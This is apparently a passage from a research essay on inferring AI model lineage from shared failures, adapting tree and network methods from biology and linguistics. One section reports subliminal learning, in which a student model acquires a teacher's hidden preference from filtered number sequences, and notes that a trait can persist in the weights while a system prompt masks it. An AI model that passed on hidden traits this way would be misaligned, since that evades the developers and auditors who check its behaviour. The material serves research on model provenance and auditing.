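A student model's weights are as far from its teacher's as from an unrelated model's. The students' answers were also no closer to their teachers' answers than those of their base models had been, although there were only seven such pairs and they varied widely. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) likewise found that similar outputs were not enough to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates. More abstract templates in the students' writing were a better guide.

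Students can pick up faults from a teacher. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly by majority vote before distillation and got wrong afterwards. On factual questions, the students often gave fluent but false answers, even when at least one of their 16 attempts was right. The paper attributes this to overconfidence that the teacher had learned from badly designed rewards. Because the students had answered these questions correctly before, they probably didn't simply inherit the failures from their base models. But the teacher's overconfidence may not be the whole cause, since training a small model to imitate answers it doesn't know might make it overconfident whatever the teacher was like.

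Merging creates a different problem, because a tree would put a half-and-half merge of the base and assistant versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B where it would put a checkpoint from partway through training. The two versions are about 0.287 apart by weights, and Ritch's merges were about 0.145 from each.

A merged model doesn't inherit behaviour evenly from its parents. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged a model trained to classify harmful prompts with one trained to refuse them. With all four merging methods, the merged model kept refusing but lost most of its ability to classify, because the refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the classification training. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that merged models may also behave unsafely in ways that neither parent did.

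The extraction test can reject a true relationship when one of the models is a merge. Suppose that a merged model, M, shares five failures with one parent, A, and four with the other, B, and that the panel has no other shared failures. Parsimony groups M with A. If the researcher removes A, M joins B. Such a move normally counts as evidence against the grouping of M with A, even though M descends from A.

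### Traits that pass through numbers

A student model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that Cloud and colleagues used to introduce the idea in 2025. A teacher model instructed to love cats continued sequences of random-looking numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than it had before training. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this works as long as the teacher and student share a base model.

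Later studies disagree about whether a shared base is essential. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because a student can learn a love of cats from the teacher's numbers only if its internal structure connects the two in the same way as the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small open models with known histories. They counted the runs in which a student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and measured how much more likely it was to do so than its own matched control.

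| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a shared base isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Models with the same base are the most likely to have inherited a failure, and hidden borrowing is also easiest between them, which makes a shared failure hard to explain. Searching the training data for examples of the failure wouldn't show whether it was inherited or borrowed.

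However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). When they tested this student with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With no system prompt, it did so in at most 13.1%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set, though Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model. Most of this work concerns favourite animals, so it is unclear how often a wrong answer to a test question would spread in the same way.

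In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down ten generations of models. Each new student was a fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained on numbers from the student before it. The first teacher mentioned owls every time, the first student 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%. Two of the three chains began with teachers chosen because most of their answers passed the filter, so a typical chain might preserve the preference less well. Without the system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, so a table of failures collected that way would not have shown the trait, even though their internal activity was still shifted towards the teachers'.

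These students need two family trees. They are all siblings by weights, since each one started from the same model, but the trait passed from one student to the next.

### Networks instead of trees

Biologists also deal with mixed ancestry, because species hybridise and bacteria pass genes to distant relatives. *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (Solís-Lemus, 2026) reviews the methods they use. One of the most popular is the ABBA-BABA test, which checks whether one of two close relatives shares more traits with an outsider than the other does.

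To adapt it to models, suppose that A and X1 share a base and that A may have learned from an unrelated model, B. Among the items that B fails and a more distant model passes, let $n_A$ be the number that A fails and X1 passes, and $n_X$ the number that X1 fails and A passes. Then

$$D=\frac{n_A-n_X}{n_A+n_X}$$

If nothing passed from B to A or X, both should match B by chance about equally often, and $D$ should be near zero. If $n_A$ is 30 and $n_X$ is 10, $D$ is 0.5, which suggests a link between A and B.

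According to Solís-Lemus, such tests often detect mixing where there was none, especially if some lineages change faster than others. The same would happen with models. Suppose B fails 100 items, of which A fails 30% and X1 fails 15%, independently of each other and of B. A alone will then fail about 25.5 of them and X1 alone about 10.5, so $D$ will be 0.42 only because A is the weaker model. Similar post-training of A and B would also raise $D$, so the test can't distinguish borrowing from convergence.

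"Ghost" lineages, which are extinct or missing from the sample, can make a species look like a hybrid when it isn't, or hide a real hybrid. The equivalent for AI is a teacher model that its developer never released.

More ambitious methods build a network in which a species can have two parents, and estimate how much of its genome came from each. They work best when mixing events are few and well separated. Solís-Lemus reports that hybrids of hybrids are hard or impossible to detect, and that most of the theory can't identify exchange between sister species. Both situations are likely among AI models. Hobbyists can merge models that are already merges, and a company can easily train one model on the outputs of a close relative.

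Linguists face a similar problem when languages borrow from their neighbours. Warnow, Evans and Nakhleh (2023), in *Progress on Constructing Phylogenetic Networks for Languages*, start with a family tree and add links between languages in contact. Each link creates a loop. They prove that enough data will reveal the shape of the network if the loops do not touch, each loop has at least six points, and researchers know in advance which features could have arisen more than once.

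That last condition is the hardest to meet with AI models, because the researcher is trying to find out whether a failure arose more than once. The method relies on cases where two languages share one feature, two others share a different one, and neither feature could have arisen twice. Ordinary pass-or-fail items would be useless, since models often learn the right answer independently. The researcher would need questions on which two models gave the same unusual wrong answer and two others shared a different one. The panel would also need at least six models, one for each point on the loop.

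A simpler option is NeighborNet, a relative of neighbour-joining that shows conflicting groupings as a web instead of choosing between them. Ritch tried both methods on 117 models that included 49 documented families. With distances based on weights, neighbour-joining recovered 35 families and NeighborNet 40. With PhyloLM's distances, which are based on models' answers, neighbour-joining recovered 20 and NeighborNet 19. Allowing for conflict therefore did not correct the errors in the answer-based tree, and the web can't show whether borrowing or something else caused the conflict.

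### Alike without being related

Models can also resemble each other because they have the same design or learned from the same text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the internal activity of 14 models on 800 problems, using a score on which 1 means that two models' patterns match apart from rotation and scale. The average score was 0.864 for untrained versions of the models, which had random weights, and 0.612 for the trained versions.

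Untrained models have learned nothing and inherited nothing, so a high score can't be evidence of common ancestry. The claim that training makes models less similar is less certain, because the paper also reports averages for the same trained models of 0.830 on easy problems and 0.897 on hard ones. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on how the researchers measure it. The result also doesn't show that architecture causes shared mistakes, since pairs of models were more alike internally when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

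*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that all nine pretrained language models it examined, which had several architectures, represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A simple count of how often each number appears in text has the same patterns. Two models can therefore share this trait just because people write some numbers more often than others. Controlled training offers better evidence about what causes a shared trait.

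A stronger similarity depended on more than the text. Fu and colleagues trained four architectures on the same data and tested whether a simple classifier could identify properties of a number, such as whether it was odd or even, from the model's representation of it. The classifier succeeded for three architectures but not for the LSTM, an older design. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, also mattered. Models that learned addition with numbers split across several tokens formed the same representation under either of two training algorithms. When each number was a single token, the result varied with the algorithm and the random seed. These experiments show that data, design and tokeniser can each make unrelated models alike in how they represent numbers, but they did not test whether the models get the same sums wrong.

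In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek the same 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. Fukui attributes the shared errors to web text, which contains far more about some scripts than others.

The count of 172 is weak evidence by itself, because four models guessing at random would all miss about 188 of 3,000 such yes-or-no questions. The models' error patterns are more convincing, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 across the ten features Fukui asked about. But they don't identify web text as the cause, because Fukui didn't vary any model's training data. Among the shared errors, wrong "yes" answers were 3.9 times as common as wrong "no" answers. A general tendency to answer yes, perhaps from post-training, could explain part of this, and the three models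 in Spiro's forecasting study also leaned towards yes. Nearly half of the shared errors were about whether a script had a religious use, where the right answer may be debatable. Without those questions, wrong "yes" answers were 1.77 times as common as wrong "no" answers.

Fukui's measurements of tokenisers suggest another possible cause of shared failures. The number of tokens needed for the same amount of text varied by a factor of 31.7 across 45 scripts, and the four tokenisers he tested were inefficient on mostly the same scripts. Models from separate companies can therefore have similar handicaps without sharing any weights.

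In a removal test, a common cause of this kind acts like Q, the third model that hid a false pair in an earlier example. If A, B and a third model all have the same tokeniser, A can stay in place when B is removed because the third model still shares its tokeniser. Biologists account for shared environments by comparing several unrelated groups that live in the same conditions. Similarly, a removal test can include more models that share the suspected cause but not the ancestry. Some already exist, such as the Pythia models that Tang and colleagues retrained from different random weights on the same text. If those models share a failure, they can't have inherited it from one another.

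### Failures that developers remove

Both species and AI models can lose traits, and biologists can allow for this in species with statistical models that give losses and gains different probabilities. But AI developers often fix a failure because someone has publicised it, and evolution has no equivalent of this. The best-known failures are therefore the least reliable evidence of descent.

Suppose models A and X1 inherited six failures from one base, and models B and Y1 inherited six others from a second base. A and B also developed four failures separately, and a fifth model, Z, has none of these. Now suppose the developers of A and B each fix five of their model's six inherited failures, while nobody updates X1 or Y1.

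| Table of failures | Steps on the true tree | Steps on a tree joining A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fixes | 20 | 28 |
| After the fixes | 20 | 18 |

The fixes turn a clearly correct tree into a wrong one, although the models' ancestry hasn't changed. The extraction test would still return A to X1 when B is removed, but only because of the one inherited failure that remains. If the developers had fixed all six, no item would show where A belonged and every tree would tie.

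Developers can also remove signs of borrowing, such as a distilled model saying that another company made it. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used trick prompts to elicit such claims and found that instruction training greatly reduced them. Some results suggested that developers had deliberately curated the data about a model's identity. A model that always gives its own name correctly may therefore still have learned from another company's outputs.

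An instruction can sometimes hide a failure that remains in a model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without its instruction against mentioning goblins, so one researcher could record the fault in GPT-5.5 while another, testing with the instruction in place, could record it as absent.

### Which models reach the panel

Biologists can re-examine a museum specimen, but an AI product can change while its name stays the same. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often from mid-March 2026, when OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality. A researcher who tested one model before such a change and its relative afterwards might wrongly attribute the resulting difference to ancestry. Researchers can keep a copy of an open model's weights, but they can keep only the answers from a closed model, so they should test the whole panel at about the same time.

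The developer's copy of an open model can disappear, and the model's listed parent can be wrong. Ritch had to test someone else's copy of MPT-7B because the developer's was no longer on Hugging Face. Of 101 parents listed on the site, two appeared to be unrelated to their supposed children. Another eight models were listed as children of the Qwen3-1.7B assistant, but their weights differed from the assistant's by about 9.5% and from the base model's by only 0.09%. Someone who chose one of these as a known relative of the assistant would wrongly assume that it had been through the same post-training. Even research models made for comparisons like this can be mislabelled. Tang and colleagues found that some Pythia models released as having different starting weights had the same ones.

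Checking the weights helps, but it can miss real descent. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training the result at length with distillation. By Ritch's measure, the two models are 1.565 apart, almost as far as unrelated models.

Released models aren't a random sample either. Suppose two unrelated models each fail a random 20% of 100 items. Before release, both developers test the same 80 items and fix every failure they find. Each model then has about four failures left, all among the 20 untested items, and the two models share 0.8 of them on average. If the four failures could fall anywhere among the 100 items, the average overlap would be 0.16. Similar release tests have made the overlap five times as large, with no common ancestor, borrowing or similar training.

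Unreleased models also leave gaps in the tree. A model that changed heavily between public versions will be on a long branch. Adding the unreleased versions to the panel would divide that branch, as adding species does in biology, but if the model is closed, only its developer can add them.
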